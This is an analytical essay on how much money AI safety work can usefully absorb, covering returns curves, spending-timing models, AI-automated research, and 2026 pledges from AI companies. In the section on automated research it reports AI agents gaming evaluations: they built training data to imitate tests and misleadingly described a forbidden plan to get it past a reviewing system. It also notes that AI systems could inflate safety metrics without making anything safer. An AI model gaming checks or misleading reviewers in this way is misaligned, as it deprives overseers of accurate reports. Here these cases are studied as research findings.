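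Unlike AI safety donors, participants in these experiments knew the odds of each amount in the range. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that groups did especially badly when they didn't know the odds, although early signs that people were willing to pay a fair share helped. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* describes the evidence as mixed, since at least one other study found that unknown odds had no significant effect.

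The experiments are a better guide to governments and companies that pay for AI safety out of their own budgets than to philanthropists, because the students in Magdeburg could have kept their money. An impartial donor spending money already set aside for charity would consider each expensive chip a good purchase, at €1 for €2 of benefit. Uncertainty would lead funders who behaved like the students to give far too little, because they can't estimate the cost of AI safety to within a factor of ten, let alone 10%.

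### How much a reduction in risk is worth

The $1 trillion value of a solution in the main example is also invented. To replace it with a better number, a donor needs to put a dollar value on reducing the risk of catastrophe, usually per 0.01 percentage point.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated a cost of about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for each reduction in risk of 0.01 percentage points. Her estimate was for research on faster responses to new diseases, chosen partly because it could absorb a lot of money. She considered the estimate conservative and thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective, so it is a poor guide to what AI safety costs. It also predates the new AI fortunes. Later estimates in effective altruism range from a few million dollars to several billion for the same reduction, partly because some people estimate what it would cost and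 others estimate the most that anyone should pay.

The economist Charles Jones reaches a much higher figure by starting from the $10 million that American regulators usually assign to a life (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual American output per head of about $86,000. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post written partly with AI, summarises his conclusion as spending 1% to 8% of American GDP a year, or about $290 billion to $1.5 trillion. The upper figures don't match, because if 1% is $290 billion, 8% is about $2.3 trillion.

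If a life is valued at $10 million, reducing everyone's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points is worth $1,000 to each of about 340 million Americans, or $340 billion in total. That is 17 times Cotra's figure, even without counting people outside America or future generations.

Suppose a solution would reduce the risk by one percentage point, and its cost is again equally likely to lie in any doubling from $1 billion to $1 trillion. If donors can't recognise success, the price they put on risk largely decides how much they should spend:

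| Price put on 0.01 points of risk | Value of a solution | Spending stops paying at |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 billion | Not worth starting |
| $1 billion | $100 billion | $14.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $2 trillion | $290 billion |
| $340 billion | $34 trillion | $1 trillion, the most it could cost |

In the top row, another dollar is still worth more than $1 when spending reaches $1 billion. But the first $1 billion can't solve the problem by itself, and the chance of success is too small to recoup it.

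The regulators' price is most relevant to a government deciding how much to raise in taxes. A philanthropist with $1 billion can't fund every project that would be worth $340 billion to Americans, so the most they should pay depends on the cheapest reductions in risk they can find. If those cost $100 million per 0.01 percentage points, the philanthropist should turn down an AI safety project that would charge $1 billion for the same reduction.

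## How a sudden technical advance changes what money can do

The cost of making AI safe may change while donors are still paying for it. If a discovery suddenly makes safety research cheaper, donors who thought the field had nearly enough money might decide that it now needs much less, or that it can use much more. Either could be right, depending on what the discovery does and how the returns to funding change as funding grows.

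### Four kinds of advance

An advance that cheaply solves part of the problem can increase the good that money does elsewhere. Suppose a solution is worth 1,000 units of good and requires both a method that keeps AI models safe and rules that make companies use it. Researchers have a 40% chance of finding the method, and each $1 million of policy work raises the chance of getting the rules by one percentage point. That $1 million does an expected 4 units of good before researchers find the method and 10 afterward. For a donor whose bar is 5 units per $1 million, the discovery moves policy work from past relative saturation to having room for funding.

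But the same discovery lowers the value of donations to work that it replaces. If $1 million instead goes to a back-up method that matters only if the main one fails, the money does 6 units of good before the discovery and none afterwards.

An advance might also make earlier safety work obsolete, for example if companies switch to a new kind of AI model on which the old methods fail. If half the field's research loses its value and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does twice as much good as before, because less useful work has already been done. But a donor who expects the switch has a reason to wait, since a result with an even chance of becoming useless before anyone needs it is worth only half as much as one that is sure to last.

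AI systems might become able to do safety research themselves. Donors could then pay for research by renting computers, which would lower its price and may relieve the shortage of experienced staff.

An advance might also shorten the time before very powerful AI arrives. Suppose a field can use $1 billion well in the coming year, and this capacity grows by 30% a year. It can use about $43 billion over ten years, but only $4 billion over three. Donors who planned to spend $20 billion evenly over ten years would have spent $2 billion in the first year if the field could have used it. If they learn that only three years remain, they have five times as much as the field can use in that time, but they still have no reason to spend less this year. Donors can therefore be spending too little each year even when they have more money than the field can ever use.

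The same advance can make safety research cheaper and shorten the time left to do it, because AI systems that can do safety research can probably also help to build more powerful AI.

### When each dollar buys ten times as much research

Let V(R) be the good done by R units of research, and let each $1 million buy p units. After x million dollars, the total good is V(px), and the next $1 million does

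p · V′(px)

units of good, where V′ is the value of one more unit of research. The donor's bar in the following examples is 2 units per $1 million. One unit of research is what $1 million bought before the advance, so p rises from 1 to 10.

Suppose returns follow a square root, so that R units of research do V = 28√R units of good. If $1 million buys p units of research and donors have already spent x million dollars, the next $1 million does 14·√(p/x) units of good. This falls to 2, the saturation point, when x = 49p. If a technical advance raises p from 1 to 10, saturation rises from $49 million to $490 million.

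If returns are logarithmic, with V = 100·ln(1 + R) and R = px, where x is spending in millions of dollars, the next $1 million adds 100/(1/p + x) units of value. This equals 2 when x = 50 − 1/p, so raising p from 1 to 10 moves the saturation point only from $49 million to $49.9 million.

A solution that takes exactly 49 units of research costs 49/p million dollars, where p is the number of units that $1 million buys. If the solution is well worth buying, an advance that raises p from 1 to 10 lowers the saturation point from $49 million to $4.9 million.

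| Returns to research | Saturation before | Saturation after | Research bought by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | $49 million | $490 million | Rises from 49 to 4,900 units |
| Logarithmic | $49 million | $49.9 million | Rises from 49 to 499 units |
| Fixed amount needed | $49 million | $4.9 million | Stays at 49 units |

When research becomes ten times cheaper, the next dollar buys ten times as much, but each new unit is worth less because the money already spent has also produced ten times as much research. With square-root returns, the value of the next unit falls to about a third, so the next dollar does about three times as much good as before. With logarithmic returns, it falls to roughly a tenth, which cancels the gain. If a fixed amount of research is enough, donors finish sooner and have nothing left to buy. Similarly, when a price drops, shoppers spend more in total only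 if they want a lot more of the product.

For any power curve, making research p times cheaper multiplies the saturation level by p^(1/η − 1). If the price falls to a tenth, the saturation level rises 46-fold with η = 0.375, a value once used for GiveWell, and 2.7-fold on Karnofsky's curve. When η is above 1, meaning returns fall faster than on the logarithmic curve, cheaper research lowers the saturation level.

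A technical advance can greatly increase the good that donations do while barely changing the saturation level. In the logarithmic example, $49 million did 391 units of good before the advance and does 620 after it, but the advance gives donors no reason to give more.

When the cost of a solution is uncertain, the result falls between the logarithmic and fixed cases. In the previous section's main example with donors who can't recognise success, cutting every possible cost to a tenth lowers the stopping point only from $145 billion to $100 billion.

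### What AI systems can already research

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 gave research tasks to the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, with very different results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents to correct ten known faults in small AI models. The faults included lying under pressure, agreeing with users' mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent had up to 48 hours. It read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score on public tests, and tried again. An automatic check rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

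For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one test, the results did not generalise, so this kind of research needs several good tests for each fault.

The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who covered seven of the ten faults. But each person had at most eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing how it performed. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

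An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours, though this excludes the graphics processors and the work of building the tests. On this kind of task, about the same money buys one untested idea from a human or some 150 tested ideas from agents. Research is not 150 times cheaper as a result, because most of the agents' attempts were variations on a few known methods. On the problem of AI agreeing with users' mistakes, for example, 98% of their proposals used the same basic approach.

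Chen and colleagues also let a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, this raised the early version's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. The audit covered only the ten faults that the data was meant to correct, so it is weak evidence of the model's safety in general. Two of the three authors also list Anthropic, which sells both models, as an affiliation.

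Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions with no score to improve. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results. One question was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given unfamiliar data.

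The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computers and wrote complete papers, but human reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible hypotheses but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Other AI systems reviewed the work and identified many of the same flaws as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

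Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use it. A larger budget therefore probably wouldn't have helped, even though the agents had not answered the questions.

The experiment covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work they were judging, and they may have preferred their own approach. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, and the results could soon change.

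The results most likely differ because the tasks differ. In 2026, donors could buy a lot of progress on faults that people already knew how to measure, but there is no good evidence yet that they could buy answers to open questions in the same way. If measurable faults are the smaller part of AI safety, a tenfold drop in the price of work on them matters much less than the tenfold examples suggest.

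### Judgement becomes the expensive part

Suppose AI systems do 80% of a research project at a tenth of the price. Experienced people still do the other 20%, choosing the question and deciding whether to believe the answer. The project then costs 28% of what it did before, so each dollar buys 3.6 times as much research instead of ten times as much. Even if the AI systems' work were free, each dollar would buy only five times as much as it did originally.

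*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that much research on making AI do what people intend consists of tasks where human approval doesn't show that the work is correct. AI systems trained to win approval could then make errors that share the same bias and that nobody notices. A company might release a dangerous model because a large body of such research suggested it was safe. In that case, funding automated research would do harm, but a donor who measured progress by the number of papers would think the money had been well spent.

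One possible remedy is to train AI systems on research that people can check and hope the skill carries over to research that people can't check. Another is to break hard tasks into pieces that people can check. Neither problem is solved, so donors who expect to buy a lot of AI research later have a reason to fund work on both now.

A related problem is cheating, which Chen and colleagues detected in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most cases were harmless because the agents had only resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agents built training data to imitate the tests, or misleadingly described a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing system. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that more capable ones might.

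*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by a member of the AI testing group Apollo Research, proposes paying for automated research in stages. A grantee might first get $5 million, including $3 million for computing, to plot a measure of safety against the money spent. If the line keeps rising, the grantee gets $14 million, and then $108 million. Donors would see how returns change over the early spending before committing most of the money.

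AI systems could learn to raise the measure without making anything safer. The post acknowledges this risk and says that funders should probably stop the programme if it happens. But they may not notice, because the measure can keep rising after it has stopped tracking safety. Before each larger payment, funders could pay an unconnected group to check the results with tests that the first group has never seen. This would cost little compared with $108 million, though it would take up more of the same scarce experts' time.

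### Access to models and computing power

Donors can buy research done by AI only if someone will sell it to them. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, who had led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety, said that more than 80% of its grant money went to salaries. She thinks that in a few years most of it might go to using AI models or renting the chips that run them. But she also thinks a company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best model to itself, and that even a company willing to sell might charge far more than donors can pay, since it could use the same chips to develop its next model.

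Cotra expects companies to keep selling access to their models at first, because the leading companies are closely matched and need the income, but she is much less sure about what happens later. Donors can protect themselves against rising prices by owning chips or shares in chip makers, which gain value when computing becomes expensive. But the shares won't help if no company will sell access, and a donor who owns chips still needs a company's permission to run its model on them.

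The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how an AI company divides its computing power during an 18-month period of very rapid progress. At the start, half goes to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator who wants more for safety has to take it from one of the other two uses. Taking it from customers immediately reduces the services they receive. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when the chips used for that research become free to serve customers.

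Which source is cheaper depends mainly on what happens to those chips afterwards. In Gan's main example, capability research is cheaper if customers would get less than 63.5% of computing power once the period is over, and customers are cheaper if they would get more. The result also changes if capability research initially uses more than about 64% of the computing power. Gan cites one company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing spending was for uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capability research is the cheaper source in either case.

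Gan's model has no donors, but a donor who pays a company for AI research is one of its customers. That donor can outbid other customers, but can't easily reach the larger share of computing power that the company keeps for its own research. If getting computing power from that share would cost donors less, persuading companies or regulators to move some of it to safety could achieve more than paying to use the models.

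In Gan's example, extra safety research paid for by customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures show that the division of computing power could matter a great deal, but they are not forecasts, because the risks and the effect of safety research are assumed.

### A 2022 model of when to spend

Donors were asking how fast to spend on AI safety well before they could buy research from AI systems. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simple model in which a donor who expects AGI in about ten years should spend 5% of their money a year during that decade, while one who expects it in about a century should spend nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year.

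In 2022 Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a much more detailed model and recommended faster spending. It has a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and divides it each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

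chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l·(S − S₀)))

S is preparedness, S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steeply the curve rises. The funder chooses the spending schedule that gives the highest average chance of success over all the dates when AGI might arrive, with a small discount for later dates.

The model needs about 40 inputs, most of them guesses. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the funder starts with $4 billion and that savings grow by 20% a year at first and 8.5% later. In the model, research gained in a year is proportional to spending raised to the power 0.3, so ten times the money buys twice the research. Research loses 3% of its value each year, while influence loses half its value in under three years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

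These are the average shares of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Middle estimate for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

The last two hard cases have ranges because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for them in different places. They estimated that donors were then spending at most 3% a year.

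Difficulty has opposite effects in the top and bottom rows because the curve is S-shaped. When safety is hard and AGI is near, the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve at all. But if AGI is decades away, the funder does better to let the savings grow and reach the steep part later.

The speed of spending mattered more in some cases than in others. The best schedule did 39% better than spending a steady 4% a year when AGI was expected around 2030 and difficulty was medium, but less than 2% better when AGI was expected around 2050 and difficulty was high. When Cook varied nearly all the inputs at once, the best constant rate was only 4% to 6% a year, so the case for spending 30% depends heavily on expecting AGI soon.

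The model can also include a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is close, after which the funder spends as much as possible. The funder did 36% better than with no warning when it had six months' warning and time to spend 10% of the money, and 56% better when it had a year's warning and time to spend 20%. The spending rates in the table assume no warning.

The economist Philip Trammell, who has studied when philanthropists should spend, thought the approach was broadly right for someone who controls the whole budget. But he found mistakes that he thought made the numbers unreliable. One was that the relative value of spending before and after the fire alarm depended on the unit used to measure money.

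The problem comes from using different powers for the two periods. For research, Cook and Corlouer raised spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, to reflect how hard it is to do useful research in a hurry. For spending of $1 billion a year, this gives:

| Unit of money | Before the alarm | After the alarm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 501 | 2.8 | 178 |
| Millions of dollars | 7.9 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
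| Billions of dollars | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The choice of unit shouldn't affect how useful money is, but a billion dollars comes out 178 times as useful before the alarm as after it when counted in dollars, and equally useful in both periods when counted in billions. The authors replied that their main results assume no spending after the alarm, and that counting in millions at least made late spending less productive, as they intended. They proposed using the same power in both periods in future and multiplying the later result by a constant, which would remove the problem. Their reply answers this objection for the table of spending rates, but not for the gains of 36% and 56%, which come from spending after the alarm.

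Trammell also objected to the assumption of a single funder. A donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how the others will respond. That makes the problem a game, and games quickly become too complicated to solve as one adds realistic details. The authors called this a fair point but thought one funder was a good enough approximation, because donors to AI safety mostly wanted the same thing. That was more plausible in 2022 than it is today, because the founders of an AI company have since pledged large sums of their own.

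A reader raised a different concern, that spending much faster might damage donors' reputations, or that donors might already be funding every worthwhile project. The model can't resolve this because it assumes an endless supply of opportunities that gradually get worse.

Cook and Corlouer derived their $4 billion from about $32 billion that they attributed to donors in effective altruism. Of this, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the exchange FTX. FTX collapsed within weeks. One version of their model allowed for uncertain growth, but hardly for losing more than half the money at once. The collapse is a good reason for donors not to hold all their savings in one company's shares.

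### Spending now or holding money

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast about early-stage research, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that donors should save most of their money to spend during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress speeds up sharply. MacAskill and Davidson think well-chosen investments could plausibly grow 10-fold to 100-fold.

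Suppose a donor's investments grow tenfold, and each dollar then buys ten times as much research. A dollar saved today would buy 100 times as much research as a dollar spent today. How much good it does depends on how much research everyone else has paid for by then:

| Total research by then | Good done by a saved dollar, square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| About the same as now | 100 | 100 |
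| Ten times as much | 32 | 10 |
| 100 times as much | 10 | 1 |

The table's unit is the good done by a dollar spent now. The bottom row could describe a world where many donors hold the same shares, wait for the same moment and all spend at once. With logarithmic returns, they gain nothing by waiting, even though their money has grown tenfold and research has become ten times cheaper. Trammell's objection concerns this situation, since saving works best for a donor whom few others imitate.

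The figures also depend on the donor being able to use the money when the time comes. If the chance of that is only 20%, because companies may not sell access or events may move too fast, each figure in the table falls to a fifth of its value. A saved dollar in the bottom row then does 2 units of good with square-root returns and 0.2 with logarithmic returns.

Manifund replies that important work takes calendar time and that money given earlier has longer to take effect. It also disputes that donors have few large opportunities now, pointing to the $20 billion it expects people to spend on the 2026 American elections. AI safety donors may not be able to spend even a small part of that sum well, because elections attract money from both sides and some of it cancels out. By Manifund's account, MacAskill would still spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year on the best existing opportunities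 in the meantime.

*We need unhobbled donors* also argues that the new fortunes will probably reach AI safety slowly and unevenly, so donors who can give immediately should start neglected projects that the largest funders won't. These projects might also be ready to use the larger sums when they arrive.

Gan's model also favours early safety research, because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger. But it assumes that safety knowledge grows with the share of computing power devoted to safety rather than the amount. In the model, a company that gives 5% of its computing power to safety learns no faster after that power has grown tenfold. The result therefore carries less weight for anyone who expects AI research to become far more productive as computing power grows.

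Waiting to learn more before choosing a plan may also be worth less than it seems. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing constant shares before knowing how well safety research works, unless the research also makes models more capable. Donors face different choices, but a similar exception probably applies to them, since they would want to know whether research has this side effect before funding a lot of it.

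Some things will be hard to buy quickly however cheap AI research becomes. Cotra mentions stockpiles of protective equipment against engineered diseases and public familiarity with the idea of a US-China treaty. Donors also can't buy every step of some research at once. A hard problem may need three or four insights that each depend on the one before, so a hundred AI systems working in parallel can find each insight sooner but still have to find them in order.

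Donors can delay spending on computing more easily than spending on training the people who will choose the questions and judge the answers. Donors who plan to buy AI research on a large scale should therefore probably pay for training, tests and access agreements now, even if they save the rest of their money for later.

A fund that holds money must also be able to release it in time. Cotra said a typical Open Philanthropy grant began with a junior employee and went through two to four layers of approval, which would be a poor way to spend $1 billion on one kind of research. If the useful period lasts only six months, a fund needs to decide beforehand who can approve such a grant and what evidence they will require.

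## Whether AI safety is close to saturation in late 2026

Anthropic, its founders and its staff have promised roughly $300 billion to public causes of all kinds, valued at the price of the company's November listing. AI safety groups probably receive about $300 million a year from philanthropists. How close the field is to saturation depends largely on how much of the promised money goes to AI safety groups, and how soon.

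### Money spent, committed and pledged

Coefficient Giving made over $140 million in technical AI safety grants in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million, some of it for other causes. Coefficient Giving also pays for policy work and training, and smaller foundations and individuals add more. A reasonable guess for the total is $300 million a year, but this is based on two funders' accounts, and the true figure could be $200 million or $500 million.

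The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, gave away very little until recently. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports grants of $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for safety research at Berkeley. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) describes a tax filing, obtained by the New York Times, that shows the foundation gave about $41 million in 2025. A programme for community organisations accounted for $40.5 million of that, so almost none of it can have gone to AI safety.

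In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised at least $1 billion of grants over the following year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Only part of this is for AI safety. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's "AI resilience" programme, wrote in mid-2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants. The programme covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, according to his *Resilience in the age of AI*. If each area received an equal share, model safety would get about $33 million. If defences against AI-assisted pandemics and cyberattacks also count as AI safety, the figure would be about $98 million.

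The foundation has also committed $25 billion to AI resilience and health together, but WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that it set no time frame. If the foundation spent the money evenly over ten years, with half going to resilience and a quarter of that half to model safety, model safety would receive about $310 million a year, which would double the field's present income. Over 30 years, it would receive only about $100 million a year.

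The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion of assets at the end of 2025 were almost entirely its stake in OpenAI and rights to more shares. It is not a private foundation, so it does not have to distribute about 5% of its assets a year, as most American private foundations do. For the OpenAI Foundation, 5% would be over $8 billion. The $1 billion it approved in 2026 is 0.6% of its assets.

Most of Anthropic's money is at an earlier stage. In March, Transformer put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion and an estimate that each founder held 1.8% of the shares. At the listing price the pledge was worth $112 billion, which implies that each founder holds about 1.3%. That smaller stake is why the pledge only tripled while the company's value quadrupled. The growth didn't require any founder to promise a larger share of their wealth, and a fall in the share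 price could reverse it.

Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The New Indian Express reports that the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it has no minimum payout and no duty to file public tax returns, though Anthropic says it will report on the fund's activities. Anthropic plans to add 2 percentage points to the fund's stake each time Anthropic's valuation passes certain milestones. The fund's first announced commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. Anthropic has also raised the possibility of paying people whose jobs AI affects.

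Anthropic employees can also pledge shares, and about half do, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company matches pledges from longer-serving employees three to one and those from newer staff one to one. TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the match could add $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

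| Money | Amount | Stage in late 2026 | Share for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical grants in 2025 | Over $140 million | Granted | All |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 grants | $1 billion | Approved, and partly paid | A fraction |
| OpenAI Foundation, longer commitment | $25 billion | Committed, with no timetable | A fraction |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion at the listing price | Promised shares that the company will control | Undecided |
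| Anthropic employees and company match | About $76 billion | Pledged, with most employee shares locked until spring | Each employee's choice |
| Anthropic founders | $112 billion | Pledged, not legally binding | Each founder's choice |

Even when employees can donate their shares, some will put them in donor-advised funds. These are charitable accounts from which a donor recommends grants later, usually with no deadline. The donor has then given the money away for tax purposes, but no AI safety group has received it.

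### How much might reach AI safety each year

If the founders eventually give 20% of their $112 billion to AI safety, and pay out a tenth of that sum each year, the field would receive

$112 billion × 0.20 × 0.10 = $2.24 billion a year

This is about seven times its present income. But both percentages are guesses, and changing them gives very different results, even if the share price stays the same:

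| Share for AI safety | 1% paid out a year | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $56 million | $280 million | $560 million |
| 20% | $224 million | $1.12 billion | $2.24 billion |
| 50% | $560 million | $2.8 billion | $5.6 billion |

A 20% share may well be too high. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money from employees and the fund will go to AI safety research and groups associated with effective altruism, but effective altruists also care about global health and animals. Coefficient Giving worries about AI more than most foundations do, yet it allocated about seven times as much to GiveWell for 2026 as it granted for technical AI safety in 2025. KSL reports that, according to the US Treasury Secretary, at least one Anthropic founder plans to donate to savings accounts for American children.

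The 10% payout rate is also high by the standards of very rich donors. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says in an Associated Press report published by KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects donors from AI companies to feel more urgency, because many of them think the technology could soon be either disastrous or enormously beneficial. Donors who expect powerful AI within five years have little reason to set up foundations meant to last a century.

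How far new money lowers the value of the next dollar depends on the returns curve. Suppose spending starts at $300 million a year and the curves describe yearly spending. An extra $2.24 billion would then reduce the value of the next dollar to 12% of its present level if returns are logarithmic, and to 34% if they grow with the square root of spending. The lowest figure in the table, $56 million, would leave it at 84% or 92%, respectively. A forecast of saturation therefore relies on guesses about donors' interests, how fast they act and the shape of the curve, and forecasters should state all three.

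The other Anthropic money could increase the total. If the Public Benefit Fund gave away 5% of its $75 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get another $375 million a year. But the fund's announced plans concern jobs, so for now there is no more reason to expect this than to expect it to give the field nothing.

### How quickly the field could use more money

Coefficient Giving's technical grants more than tripled in a year, and its staff judged that impact per dollar changed little. This is some of the best evidence on how much more money the field can absorb. If the whole field could grow at that rate, it could use the extra $2.24 billion in less than two years. But growing a field from $300 million to $1 billion is usually harder than growing one funder's grants from $40 million to $140 million, because one funder can take over projects that others would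 have paid for and hire some of the people whom other funders supported.

At slower rates, absorbing the extra $2.24 billion would take much longer:

| Growth in what the field can use well | Time to reach $2.54 billion a year |
|---|---|
| 30% a year | 8 years |
| 50% a year | 5 years |
| 100% a year | 3 years |

The faster rates look ambitious because they would require so many staff. If 80% of the extra money paid for staff, at $250,000 a year each including overheads, it would employ about 7,200 people. On the same assumptions, present spending would employ about 1,000. Anthropic has 5,300 employees. Groups could hire many engineers from the software industry, but they would also need hundreds of people who already know the field well enough to supervise them. AI systems that can do research may reduce the number of staff needed, though probably not the need for experienced judgement.

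Coefficient Giving's three technical grant investigators handled about $47 million each in 2025, and at that rate $2.24 billion would need about 48 investigators. They might choose grants less well as the best-known projects ran out, but finding a few dozen good grantmakers still looks much easier than finding thousands of researchers.

In the short term, though, a shortage of grantmakers can hold up money that the field could use. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, which had $167 billion, described its team as still small and was hiring for more than 20 roles, including one to build its grantmaking system. It was also recruiting someone to run its grants for model safety, according to its *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*. Its slow spending until then is therefore weak evidence of how many good projects existed.

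Rejected applications could show more directly whether the field has unused capacity, but only if they were rejected for lack of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulations of larger budgets come close to providing this evidence. In 2025, its evaluators could place an extra $15 million, which would have raised their total recommendations by over 40%. OpenAI, which has funded a British government programme for AI alignment research, describes "a large pool of proposals that have undergone expert review". This suggests that researchers have more ideas than funding, but reviewers may have thought many of the proposals weak. The number they approved but could not fund would be far more informative.

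There is decent evidence that the field could use tens of millions of dollars more each year, and probably a few hundred million more after a year or two of preparation. There is no comparable evidence that it could use an extra $2 billion well in 2027. Most of the disagreement about over-funding concerns amounts between a few hundred million and $2 billion.

### How earlier verdicts held up

In 2021 many donors in effective altruism thought they had a surplus, since by Benjamin Todd's estimate they were spending only about 1% of their capital a year. They were right that people who could start and run good projects were scarcer than money. But they counted uncertain wealth, much of it Sam Bankman-Fried's, as money they already had.

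After FTX collapsed in November 2022, groups lost the grants they were expecting and had to worry about keeping those they had already received. According to Transformer, Future Fund grants were subject to clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's administrators try to recover money it has paid out. The surplus was gone, but projects worth funding in October were still worth funding in December, and researchers had fewer places to apply.

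By 2023 people commonly called the field "funding-limited", which was fair for groups that had hired staff expecting FTX money and for new projects that could not find funders. But the shortage was uneven. That year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's early grants exceeded its evaluators' later recommendations by $2.5 million, so some groups had more than the evaluators thought they should get while others were closing.

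The complaint in 2024 was more specific. Good Ventures, which supplied most of the money Open Philanthropy directed, would not fund certain kinds of work, and other donors were too small to replace it. This verdict holds up best of the four because it identified which work lacked money and why. It is also consistent with what happened next, when technical grants grew rapidly while some other groups still struggled.

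The first three verdicts changed mainly with donors' wealth. Between 2021 and 2023, a donor who read only about the work, and not about the stock market or FTX, would have had little reason to change their mind about the returns curve. Anthropic's listing similarly makes it tempting to conclude that saturation is closer, even before any new project has received a dollar.

### The case for more funders

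Coefficient Giving wants more donors to fund AI safety alongside it. It has argued that they can find opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants it makes with Good Ventures' money. These opportunities exist because Good Ventures won't fund some projects and some groups need income from several sources to be independent.

If Good Ventures stops at its bar, these opportunities are worth two to five times the bar, and the field has not reached relative saturation for a donor who shares it. Funding for the opportunities would have to grow two- to fivefold before they fell to the bar with logarithmic returns, and four- to 25-fold with square-root returns. Across the whole field, the extra $2.24 billion would multiply funding by about 8.5. That is enough to reach the bar with logarithmic returns, but with square-root returns it is enough only if the opportunities are now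 worth less than about three times the bar.

The claim could therefore be correct today and out of date two years after the founders start giving. It also predates the listing, and it is Coefficient Giving's opinion of its own grants and of the alternatives it recommends. Coefficient Giving invites donors who plan to give more than $250,000 a year to work with it, so it would gain influence if they accepted. But it also tells them that its own last grants are the weaker option, so it seems unlikely to be exaggerating its own success.

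Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said in July that the organization might grow a lot but that he saw "a great deal of room for other organizations and approaches". He was talking about philanthropy in general as fortunes made from AI grow, so the remark shouldn't count as a second estimate for AI safety.

### Technical research and political advocacy

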